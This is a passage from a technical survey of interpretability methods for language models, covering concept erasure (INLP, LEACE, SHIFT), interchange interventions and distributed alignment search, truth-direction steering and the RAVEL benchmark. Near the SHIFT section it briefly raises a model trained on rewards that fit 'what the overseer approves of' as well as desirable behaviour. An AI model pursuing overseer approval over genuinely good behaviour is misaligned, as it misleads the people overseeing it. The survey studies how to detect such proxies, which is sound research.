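Here *μ* is the average of all states. The matrix *W* rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, *Q* keeps only the directions that correlate with the variable, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no variable, LEACE subtracts from each state some multiple of the difference between the two class averages.

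Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on each layer of BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect up to layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. The choice between INLP and LEACE would thus have changed a researcher's conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech.

Because LEACE does so little incidental damage, a researcher can apply it at every layer, so that later layers cannot recover the variable linearly from what remains. In the language model LLaMA-7B, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method, which does not adjust for correlations among the entries of the hidden state, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each word from its frequency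 alone (2.90). Belrose and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech if they had used only the older method.

### A probe for the proxy can point partly along the fact

Parts of speech are fairly easy to erase. A proxy is harder because it correlates with the fact, so removing the proxy can also damage the model's representation of the fact. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when a probe could read the proxy perfectly without using the fact.

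A small example shows how. Suppose that a network answers by the first number of its hidden state, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and ignores the second. The second number carries the proxy, and it happens to be larger in conflict cases:

| Statement | State | After projecting out (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| true, widely believed | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| false, widely disbelieved | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
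| true, widely disbelieved | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| false, widely believed | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |

A probe with weights (0, 1) classifies the proxy correctly in every row. So does a probe with weights (1, 1), which scores the rows 2, −2, −2 and 2. Common training methods tend to find the boundary farthest from the nearest example. That distance is 1 for the first probe and about 1.41 for the second, so these methods tend to produce the second, which gives the fact as much weight as the proxy. Projecting out the second probe's direction sets the first number to zero in the ordinary cases. The network can then no longer answer them, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had depended on the proxy.

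Kumar and colleagues looked for this failure in trained classifiers. They trained *clean* classifiers on examples that all had the same proxy value, so the proxy could not help predict the label. They then ran INLP on data in which the proxy and label were correlated. If INLP removed only the proxy, the clean classifiers should have kept their accuracy.

In one artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words in a sentence, and the proxy was the sentence's length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. In another task, the classifier had to detect contradictions between sentences, and the proxy was the presence of words such as "never". The same happened there at every level of correlation above zero.

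Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. When length and label agreed in 80% of the artificial examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, the erasure had made a clean classifier depend on length. Changing only the length of a sentence shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

The controls in amnesic probing would not reliably catch this. Removing the fact does more damage than removing random directions, so the first control makes the damage look specific to the proxy. The second control restores the proxy's value, which also reveals the fact in most cases, so accuracy may largely recover.

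LEACE has a version of the same problem, although it doesn't train a probe. Suppose T and P agree in 90% of cases in the earlier network with state (3T, P). The average state is then (2.4, 1) when P = +1 and (−2.4, −1) when P = −1. LEACE makes these averages equal by subtracting from each state the average for its value of P, which leaves (3T − 2.4P, 0).

After the erasure, a linear probe trained in the usual way to predict P does no better than a constant guess. But P still affects the output. Before the erasure, the output for a true statement was 4 if most people believed it and 2 if they did not. Now it is 0.6 if they believe it and 5.4 if they do not. Changing P while holding T fixed therefore moves the output by 4.8 instead of 2, so the erasure has more than doubled the effect of the variable it was meant to remove.

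He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no eraser can avoid this dilemma. Suppose that after erasure the average state depends only on the fact, and is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If popularity matches truth for 90% of statements, widely believed statements average 0.8 and widely disbelieved ones −0.8, so a linear probe can still read popularity. An eraser can prevent this only by removing the difference between true and false statements or by leaving some information about popularity within each group. The researchers found such leftover information after LEACE in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

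This may explain a result Belrose and colleagues obtained with biographies. They erased gender from BERT's hidden states and measured how well a classifier could still identify people's professions. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited states, the gap rose to 0.158.

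### Using labels for both variables

When a probe for the proxy also picks up the fact, one remedy is to estimate the two together. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, train one probe for the fact and one for the proxy at the same time and require their directions to be at right angles. They temporarily remove the fact's direction and repeat until no information about the fact remains, so that the next proxy direction cannot include any. They then repeat the whole procedure to find further proxy directions.

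The method counts a direction as part of the proxy only if it passes two statistical tests. The direction must predict the proxy better than chance, and better than it predicts the fact. INLP requires only the first, so it can remove a direction that mainly carries the fact.

On two image datasets, joint estimation preserved accuracy better than INLP and LEACE, especially when the correlation was strong. On sentence pairs, where the proxy was a pair of exclamation marks, it did about as well as LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that BERT's training had made the two variables overlap, which would violate the assumption of right angles. However, in a repeat of Kumar and colleagues' check on a clean BERT classifier, joint estimation was the only method that did not reduce accuracy.

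He and colleagues take a simpler approach, a variant of LEACE that removes the difference the proxy makes among examples with the same label. In the two-number network, widely believed and widely disbelieved truths have the states (3, 1) and (3, −1), which differ only in the second number. Removing that difference leaves (3T, 0), as it should. In chest X-rays, where the fact was a collapsed lung and the proxy was a chest tube, this variant recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost through ordinary LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues had taken a similar precaution with INLP by training each gender probe on people from a single profession.

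*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a different condition to LEACE, that the erased states keep their original covariance with the fact. This tended to preserve more accuracy when the correlation was high.

All of these remedies need conflict cases. If the proxy always matched the fact, no direction could predict the proxy better than it predicts the fact, so joint estimation would find nothing to remove. No true statement would be widely disbelieved, so there would be no difference in belief among true statements to erase. No eraser could remove all covariance with the proxy while keeping the covariance with the fact, because the two would be equal.

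### Truth directions that work everywhere or in one domain

Erasure can also show how many directions carry a variable. Ying and colleagues used it to investigate whether a language model has one general truth direction or a separate one for each type of statement. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on true and false statements of five types (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and on several kinds of lying.

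They first trained a probe on all the domains together, projected out its direction, and repeated this to get several orthogonal general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about concealing insider trading. After removing the general directions, along with others that only some domains shared, they trained a new probe on each domain. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

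In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase truth from one type of statement and retrained probes on the rest. The new probes were perfect on their training type and at chance on the erased type. They transferred to some of the remaining types but not others, depending on which type the researchers had erased. This suggests that some kinds of truth share directions that others don't, which would explain why some studies find a general truth direction and others find that probes do not transfer.

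Wording could also explain the domain-specific directions. Another language model wrote most of the statements, and its false statements about fiction, for example, might share some quirk of phrasing. A probe could use that quirk after the general directions were removed, but the probe would fail in other domains. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain such cues.

These erasures also tested only what new probes could read, not whether the model's answers changed. To test whether a model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered a smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer and a wrong one. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. They suggest that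 the general direction may be a combination of specific ones that a probe can read but the model does not use. They also note that testing on factual questions gives an advantage to directions learned from factual statements.

### Letting people decide which features to remove

When no conflict cases are available, human judgement can distinguish the fact from the proxy. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a method called SHIFT. The method finds the features that a classifier depends on, people interpret each one, and the method removes those that should not matter.

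They tested it on two sets of biographies of professors and nurses. In the *ambiguous set*, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The *balanced set* has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so half of its biographies are conflict cases. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the hidden states that Pythia-70M, a small language model, produced for the ambiguous set. They kept the balanced set for testing and for comparison methods.

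SHIFT then takes four steps:

1. Sparse autoencoders re-express the model's hidden states as features, and the researchers estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero. In this experiment, 67 features had a large enough effect to keep.
2. People inspect each feature. They look at the passages of general text that activate it most strongly and at the words that it makes more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women.
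3. The researchers set those 55 features to zero.
4. Optionally, they retrain the classifier on the ambiguous set with the features still removed.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on the gender labels. The last column, accuracy on the conflict cases, equals the profession score minus the gender score plus 50, because the profession and gender labels match in half of the balanced set and conflict in the other half.

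| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups | Profession, conflict cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| 55 features, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
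| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The original classifier mostly followed gender and got about three-quarters of the conflict cases wrong. SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as a classifier trained on the balanced set, without using any labelled conflict cases. *Concept bottleneck probing*, which classifies a text by how closely its hidden state matches a list of chosen concepts, also needs no conflict cases but did less well.

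Two comparisons help explain the result. Marks and colleagues could not apply SHIFT to individual neurons, because people could interpret almost none of them. Even when the balanced labels were used to choose which neurons to remove, the classifier got only about half of the conflict cases right. With sparse autoencoder features, choosing by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, and better on the worst group.

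In this experiment, the general text and the inspectors' own knowledge supplied the information that the ambiguous set lacks. Ordinary writing sometimes mentions women without mentioning nurses, so a person can see that a feature responds to "she" and "her" in passages unrelated to nursing. This human judgement replaces labelled conflict cases, so the method is only as reliable as the judgement.

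People can misjudge a feature in two ways. If they keep one that represents gender, the classifier can keep using it, and retraining may make the classifier rely on it more because gender predicts the label perfectly in the ambiguous set. If they remove one that represents profession, the classifier loses legitimate evidence and may rely on whatever gender information remains. Neither mistake necessarily lowers accuracy on the ambiguous set. Marks and colleagues could tell that their judgements were good only because they also had the balanced set, which someone who needed SHIFT would not have.

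People also can't judge some parts of the hidden state. The sparse autoencoders failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the hidden states, and a proxy in that remainder has no feature to inspect. The high final score suggests that this hardly mattered for gender in Pythia-70M, but it might for another proxy or model.

Later papers choose the features differently. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the judgement, either by asking a language model which features are irrelevant or by choosing those that align best with a probe for the proxy. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) selects features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set. Using a language model keeps SHIFT's main advantage, but selecting with the balanced set loses it, because anyone with those labels could train on them directly.

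Removal can also happen during training. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes chosen directions from a model's hidden states during fine-tuning, so that the model cannot learn to rely on them. Someone still has to choose the right directions, and a wrong choice could again go unnoticed if the training data contain no conflict cases.

Gender is probably an easy proxy for people to recognise. Marks and colleagues also had a harder case in mind, in which the rewards used to train a model fit "what the overseer approves of" and "desirable behaviour" equally well. To apply SHIFT there, a person would have to look at the passages that activate a feature and decide which of the two it represents. The passages would help only if some showed an overseer approving of something bad and the person noticed that it was bad.

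## Swapping one variable from another input into the hidden state

Erasing a variable tests only whether a network needs it. An interchange intervention tests what the network would output if the variable had another value, by copying in the value from a run on a different input. A hypothesis about the network then predicts exactly what that output should be.

### Checking a network against a diagram

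The hypothesis is a small causal diagram in which each variable depends on earlier ones. A simple example, adapted from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), adds the first two of three numbers to get a subtotal, then adds the third. For the input 4, 2, 8, the subtotal is 6 and the output is 14. For 3, 8, 7, the subtotal is 11 and the output is 18. Replacing the first subtotal with the second gives 11 + 8 = 19, which is not the correct answer to either problem. If a network computes the subtotal in some part of its hidden state, copying that part from the second run into the first should also produce 19.

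The *base* run receives the value, and the *source* run supplies it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the predicted output the *counterfactual label*. A diagram is a *causal abstraction* of a network when the two agree under every intervention. The diagram leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly describes how its own variables affect the output. Strictly, "every intervention" includes values that no input would produce. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that researchers may be able to check only states that arise from actual inputs, which supports a weaker claim.

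Agreement is rarely perfect, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the diagram predicts. A tiny network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, makes this easy to count. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 1 or 0, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. Its hidden state has two numbers:

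*H*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *H*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network answers "yes" if *H*₁ + *H*₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that *H*₁ carries *x*₁ and *H*₂ carries *x*₂. With the base (0, 1), *H*₂ stays at 0.94, and copying *H*₁ from each possible source gives these results:

| Source | *H*₁ from the source | New sum | Network | Diagram |
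|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.94 | no | no |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.60 | no | no |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 1.88 | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.54 | no | yes |

The last swap fails. All twelve swaps with the other three bases succeed, so the accuracy is 15 out of 16, or 94%. The average does not show which swap failed. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for groups of inputs on which a hypothesis always holds, and uses the remaining inputs to improve the hypothesis.

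### Learning which directions to swap

The swap failed because each hidden number mixes the two inputs. Rotating the state by 20 degrees undoes the mixing:

*Y*₁ = 0.94*H*₁ + 0.34*H*₂ and *Y*₂ = −0.34*H*₁ + 0.94*H*₂

Now *Y*₁ equals *x*₁ and *Y*₂ equals *x*₂. In the new coordinates, the base (0, 1) has the state (0, 1) and the source (1, 1) has (1, 1). Copying *Y*₁ from the source turns the base state into (1, 1), and rotating back gives *H*₁ = 0.60 and *H*₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "yes", as the diagram predicts. All 16 swaps now succeed.

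In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by training:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram. Choose a layer, a position and the number of dimensions, *k*, that the variable may occupy.
2. Pick a base and a source, and work out the diagram's output *y* after the swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs, record the hidden states *h*_b and *h*_s, and multiply each by a rotation *R*.
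4. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust *R* so that the network gives *y* a higher probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat for many pairs, then measure the accuracy on new ones.

The new hidden state is

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹[(1 − *m*) ∘ *Rh*_b + *m* ∘ *Rh*_s]

Here *m* is a list of *k* ones followed by zeros, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The training loss is the sum of −log *p*(*y* | *h*′) over all pairs. A swap adds about 0.1 to the loss if it gives the predicted output a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. If the diagram has two variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source.

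Choosing *k* takes trial and error, since a hidden state may have thousands of dimensions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, proposed *Boundless DAS*, which learns it. Their method replaces the ones and zeros in *m* with adjustable weights:

*m*ᵢ = σ((*i* − *b*₀)/β) × σ((*b*₁ − *i*)/β)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the boundaries of the block, and β controls how sharp they are. With boundaries at 0 and 3 and β = 1, the second coordinate takes 64% of its value from the source and the fourth takes 26%. At β = 0.1, these shares are very close to 100% and 0%. The researchers lower β during training so that the boundaries can adjust smoothly at first and later select a definite number of dimensions.

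### Sources that separate the fact from the proxy

Suppose a researcher uses DAS on the quiz of well-known capitals to find where a network stores truth. Under the hypothesis "answer T", the network should give the source's answer after the swap. It should do the same under "answer P", because T and P are equal in every source. Every pair therefore has the same label under both hypotheses, so DAS minimises the same loss, and an accuracy of 100% would fit either one.

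Copying the entire hidden state would also achieve a perfect score if that state contained everything the later layers use, because the rest of the run would repeat the source run. This *whole-state patching* can show where information passes through the network, but not which variable carries it.

Conflict cases make the predictions differ. Take the earlier two-number network with the state (3T, P), where a positive sum means "yes". The base is "Rome is the capital of France", with the state (−3, −1), and the researcher copies only the first number:

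| Source | New state | Network | "Answer T" predicts | "Answer P" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| well-known truth | (3, −1) | yes | yes | yes |
| well-known falsehood | (−3, −1) | no | no | no |
| popular myth | (−3, −1) | no | no | yes |
| unpopular truth | (3, −1) | yes | yes | no |

With all four sources, the swap scores 100% under "answer T" and 50% under "answer P". With only the first two, it scores 100% under both.

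Other hypotheses are easier to separate, because ordinary inputs already give their variables different values. Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, whether a price fell within a stated range. They compared four diagrams that each solve the task perfectly. The first checks the lower bound as a separate step, and the second does this for both bounds. The third calculates the midpoint of the range and the price's distance from it, and the fourth stores the whole range as one variable.

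A single swap can distinguish two of these. Suppose the base input has a price of $1 and a range of $3 to $7, and the source input has a price of $5 and a range of $2 to $6. Copying "the price is above the lower bound" from the source should change the answer from "no" to "yes", since $1 is below $7. Copying the source's midpoint, $4, should leave the answer at "no", because $1 is $3 from that midpoint and the base range extends only $2 on either side of its midpoint.

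Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, and the two diagrams with boundary checks reached at least that accuracy on swaps. The other two peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the bounds. Ordinary questions could not have provided it, because all four diagrams give the same answers to them.

### An entailment variable made of two words

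Even when a hypothesis passes, the variable may consist of simpler ones. Geiger and colleagues found a clear case when they compared two tasks.

The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is "true" if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or if neither does, as in (A, B, C, D), and "false" if only one does, as in (A, B, C, C). The diagram has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. In a small network that solved the task perfectly, DAS reached 100% in the first layer, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS never did much better than chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two relations.

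A subspace that passes this test could still just store the objects, since copying both objects also copies whether they match. To check, the researchers kept the subspace for the first pair and trained a second rotation inside it, looking for a smaller part that carried the first object's identity. Swapping the best part they found scored only about 51%, so the network seems to have kept whether the objects match and discarded which object came first.

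The second task used sentence pairs that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Putting "not" in both sentences reverses the direction of entailment, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The diagram has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether "not" is present. In the language model BERT, fine-tuned for this task, DAS again reached 100%, using 256 dimensions for each variable.

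This time the second rotation succeeded, and swaps of a single word's identity inside the entailment subspace scored up to 98%. For example, if the base pair is "poodle" and "dog", replacing only "poodle" with "animal" should cancel the entailment, and BERT's output nearly always matched such predictions. The apparent entailment variable therefore stored the two words' identities, from which later layers could work out whether one entailed the other. A supposed truth variable could also be just a store of words. A subspace that holds "Paris" and "France" would pass many swap tests for truth without separately recording whether the statement is true.

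Geiger and colleagues report these accuracies on the same pairs they used to train the rotations. This matters little for the small network, which had at most 32 neurons per layer and 640,000 training pairs. But BERT's rotation has almost 590,000 entries, and they trained it on at most 24,000 pairs, so accuracy on new pairs would be stronger evidence.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the accuracy of swaps in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. This happened even though DAS uses a linear map, which is far more restricted than the maps that can match any algorithm to any network. A large enough hidden state can contain useful directions by luck, so DAS scores need to be compared with a baseline.

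### Adding a truth vector

The best-known interventions on truth directions add a vector to the hidden state instead of copying a value into it. Before adding a vector, Marks and Tegmark used whole-state patching to decide where to add it. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and copied in states from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time. Copying had large effects at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the states at the end of the statement encoded whether it was true, but copying them whole also copied everything else in them that differed between the two statements.

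They then took truth directions from several datasets and added them to the states for false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted them from the states for true ones. They scaled each vector so that, according to its probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and defined the effect as the share of the gap between false and true statements that the vector closed. If false statements average −0.8, true ones average 0.8 and the vector moves the false ones to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. The table gives the effects on LLaMA-2-13B.

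| Data behind the vector | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| cities and their negations | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The second row is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, since a vector from statements about cities almost reversed the model's judgement of statements about Spanish vocabulary. The direction found by logistic regression had a much weaker effect, although logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

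The last row casts doubt on calling this a truth direction. Its vector comes from the nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings, yet it closed 70% of the gap in one direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish statements. Training on a dataset together with its opposites should help remove such proxies. This strengthened the effect for cities but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26 for statements that one number is larger than another.

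Swaps could help separate these possibilities. In the two-number network, the average true state on the quiz minus the average false one is (6, 2), a vector that includes P as well as T. Adding it to (−3, −1), the state for a well-known falsehood, gives (3, 1), an ordinary true state. Adding it to (−3, 1), the state for a popular myth, gives (3, 3), which no statement produces. Copying the first number from a true statement's state instead would set it to 3 in both cases and leave the second number unchanged.

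A swap also lets researchers make a separate prediction for each source. Copying truth from one true statement into another should change nothing, while copying truth from a true but unlikely statement should have the opposite effect to copying likelihood from that statement. A fixed vector has no source, so it doesn't allow this comparison, but it is easier to use because it requires no diagram and researchers can vary its strength.

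Reversing an answer also does not identify a unique direction. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) trained sets of up to five mutually perpendicular vectors. They trained the vectors to make a model answer "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true ones when removed, while barely changing its responses to unrelated instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing random mixtures of all five vectors reversed every answer. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, a single vector reversed every answer, but mixtures of five reversed only 27%. However, the training objective always pairs "true" with "Yes", so a direction that merely favoured the word "Yes" would also satisfy the first two requirements.

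Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, avoided this by changing the hidden state of one sentence and measuring another sentence. In one example, the prompt asks when New York has its shortest days. A premise says that December falls in winter there, which supports the answer "December" and contradicts "June". The researchers moved the hidden state of such premises along a direction, away from truth, then used a probe on the same direction to score the answer that followed.

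In LLaMA-2-13B, the scores of supported answers fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those of contradicted answers rose. A vector that made everything after it look less true would have lowered both, so the model seems to use this direction when it relates one sentence to another. But the scores came from a probe, so the model's own answers might not change. The researchers applied the shift at the word "correct" in "this statement is correct", so it may have changed whether the text appeared to assert the premise, rather than whether the model judged the premise true.

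Schouten and colleagues also found that the probes responded to irrelevant text. For probes trained without premises, adding an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often changed the score about as much as adding the real premise. Training with premises roughly halved these effects in many cases. They conclude that current truth probes do not justify attributing beliefs to a model.

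### Controls in two recent studies

More recent work more carefully rules out effects that any change to the hidden state might have. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction as it generated answers. Its error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push away from correctness and 52% with the strongest push towards it, a total effect of 9.1 points. Steering along a random direction changed the rate by 0.8 points, and steering at right angles to the probe's direction changed it by 0.3. Across six models, the effect of steering along the probe's direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

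Cho and colleagues found that erasing the direction reduced their probes to chance, which shows that the probes need it, but not how many dimensions the model uses. To estimate that number, they used DAS with 1 to 32 dimensions, training swaps between correct and incorrect answers to reverse the predicted correctness. Swapping one to five dimensions worked best in all five models. They conclude that at most five carry the effect, though the scores at 32 dimensions were only slightly lower (0.894 rather than 0.916 in Qwen2-7B). A small subspace is evidently enough for the swap, but the model may use more dimensions.

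These controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary push would have reduced errors, but they cannot show that the direction represents correctness. Wrong answers in TruthfulQA often repeat popular misconceptions, so a direction for contradicting popular belief could have produced the same results. On HaluEval, another question-answering dataset, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' different structures, but a proxy whose correlation with correctness reverses between the datasets would also explain it. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the interventions work across datasets.

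Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how a model keeps facts about different contexts apart. In a typical text, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. The researchers looked for a subspace that selects which context the model reads the colour from. They measured how often a swap made Qwen2.5-3B give the painting's colour:

| Part swapped | Painting's colour given |
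|---|---|
| one random direction | 58.3% |
| difference between the average states for the two contexts | 58.3% |
| one direction learned by DAS | 88.3% |
| two directions learned by DAS | 96.7% |
| four directions learned by DAS | 100% |

Without the random direction for comparison, 58.3% might have looked like a partial success for the difference of averages. The researchers attribute the random-direction baseline to the painting's colour leaking from the source through any direction, and they count only improvement over that baseline as evidence.

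Steering by adding the difference of averages changed 48% of answers, but 20 random vectors of the same length changed between 16% and 58%. Under an identical protocol, three single random draws gave results ranging from 2% to 57%, so a study with only one random control could find either that steering beats random vectors or that it doesn't. Cho and colleagues describe only one random direction and its component at right angles to the probe's direction, but similar results in six models make luck a less likely explanation.

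Steele and colleagues also tested whether the swap copied "read from the painting" or a particular colour, such as "green". Both would produce the same answer if the source and base had the same painted colour, so they used sources with a different one. The model then usually gave the colour of the base's own painting, and gave the source's colour at most 13% of the time, which shows that the swap had mainly carried the choice of context.

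They then trained a subspace on one type of context, such as a hypothetical situation, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs and the past. They scored the transfer on a scale from 0, the effect of a random subspace, to 1, the effect of the trained subspace on its own type. For example, if a random subspace changes 33% of answers, and the trained one changes 100% on its own type and 82% on another, the score is (82 − 33)/(100 − 33) = 0.73. Before running the test, they decided that a score of 0.7 would count as evidence of a shared mechanism. The three models averaged 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. Two of these averages only just pass, and some individual runs fell below 0.7.

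A last experiment tested whether the model reasons with the same colour it reports. The prompt included a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed who received the object. Swapping another subspace, trained to change the recipient, always did so and also changed the reported colour 32% of the time. The two were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where swapping the subspace trained on colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time. The experiment covered only one rule, but it suggests that a swap may change whether a model calls a statement true without changing what the model infers from it.

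## Benchmarks that score how cleanly two attributes come apart

Steele and colleagues checked whether a swap that changed an object's colour also changed who received it. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from checks of this kind. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

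### Giving Paris the continent of Tokyo

Suppose a researcher thinks that some subspace of the hidden state encodes a city's continent. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the hidden state at the end of the city's name. Then they run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the subspace's value at "Paris" with the one from "Tokyo". If the model now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", the subspace affects which continent the model gives.

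The researcher then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the subspace also encodes the language, or something that determines it, such as the country.

Huang and colleagues turn these checks into three scores:

- *Cause* covers questions about the target attribute. It is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source city's value.
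- *Iso*, short for isolation, covers questions about the other attributes. It is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base city's value, averaged over those attributes.
- *Disentangle* is the average of Cause and Iso.

Here is an invented set of six swaps of the supposed continent subspace:

| Question | Paris, with Tokyo as source | Cairo, with Toronto as source |
|---|---|---|
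| continent | Asia (correct) | Africa (should be North America) |
| country | France (correct) | Egypt (correct) |
| language | French (correct) | English (should be Arabic) |

Cause is 1/2. The isolation is 1 for country and 1/2 for language, so Iso is 0.75 and Disentangle is 0.625.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because a researcher can average 0.5 across Cause and Iso without finding anything. Copying nothing leaves every answer unchanged, so Cause is 0 and Iso is 1. Copying the whole state ideally changes every answer to the source city's, so Cause is 1 and Iso is 0.

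The averaging in Iso can also hide an entangled pair. For a city's country, Iso averages over five other attributes. If swapping the country always changed the language too but left the other four alone, Iso would be 0.8 and Disentangle 0.9. Anyone interested in a particular pair has to look at the scores for that pair.

### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues tested the language model Llama2-7B first on entities, and then on prompt wordings, that they had not used to find the subspaces. The table gives Disentangle scores as percentages, averaged over the five entity types.

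| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| copying the whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| choosing individual entries of the state | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Without any swap, the model answered about 95% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so a method that copied nothing would have scored about 48%. The sparse autoencoders scored no higher on average. When the attribute was a city's language, swapping their features changed the answer in only 5% of swaps on new cities.

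Copying the whole state scored near 40%, worse than copying nothing. It would have scored about 50% if every answer had matched either the base or the source. The lower score suggests that roughly a fifth of the answers matched neither, presumably because the swap disrupted the model.

*Multi-task DAS*, the best method, was new. Ordinary DAS trains a subspace only to change the target attribute. Multi-task DAS adds a penalty for changing the others:

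loss = (error on the target attribute) + (average error on the other attributes)

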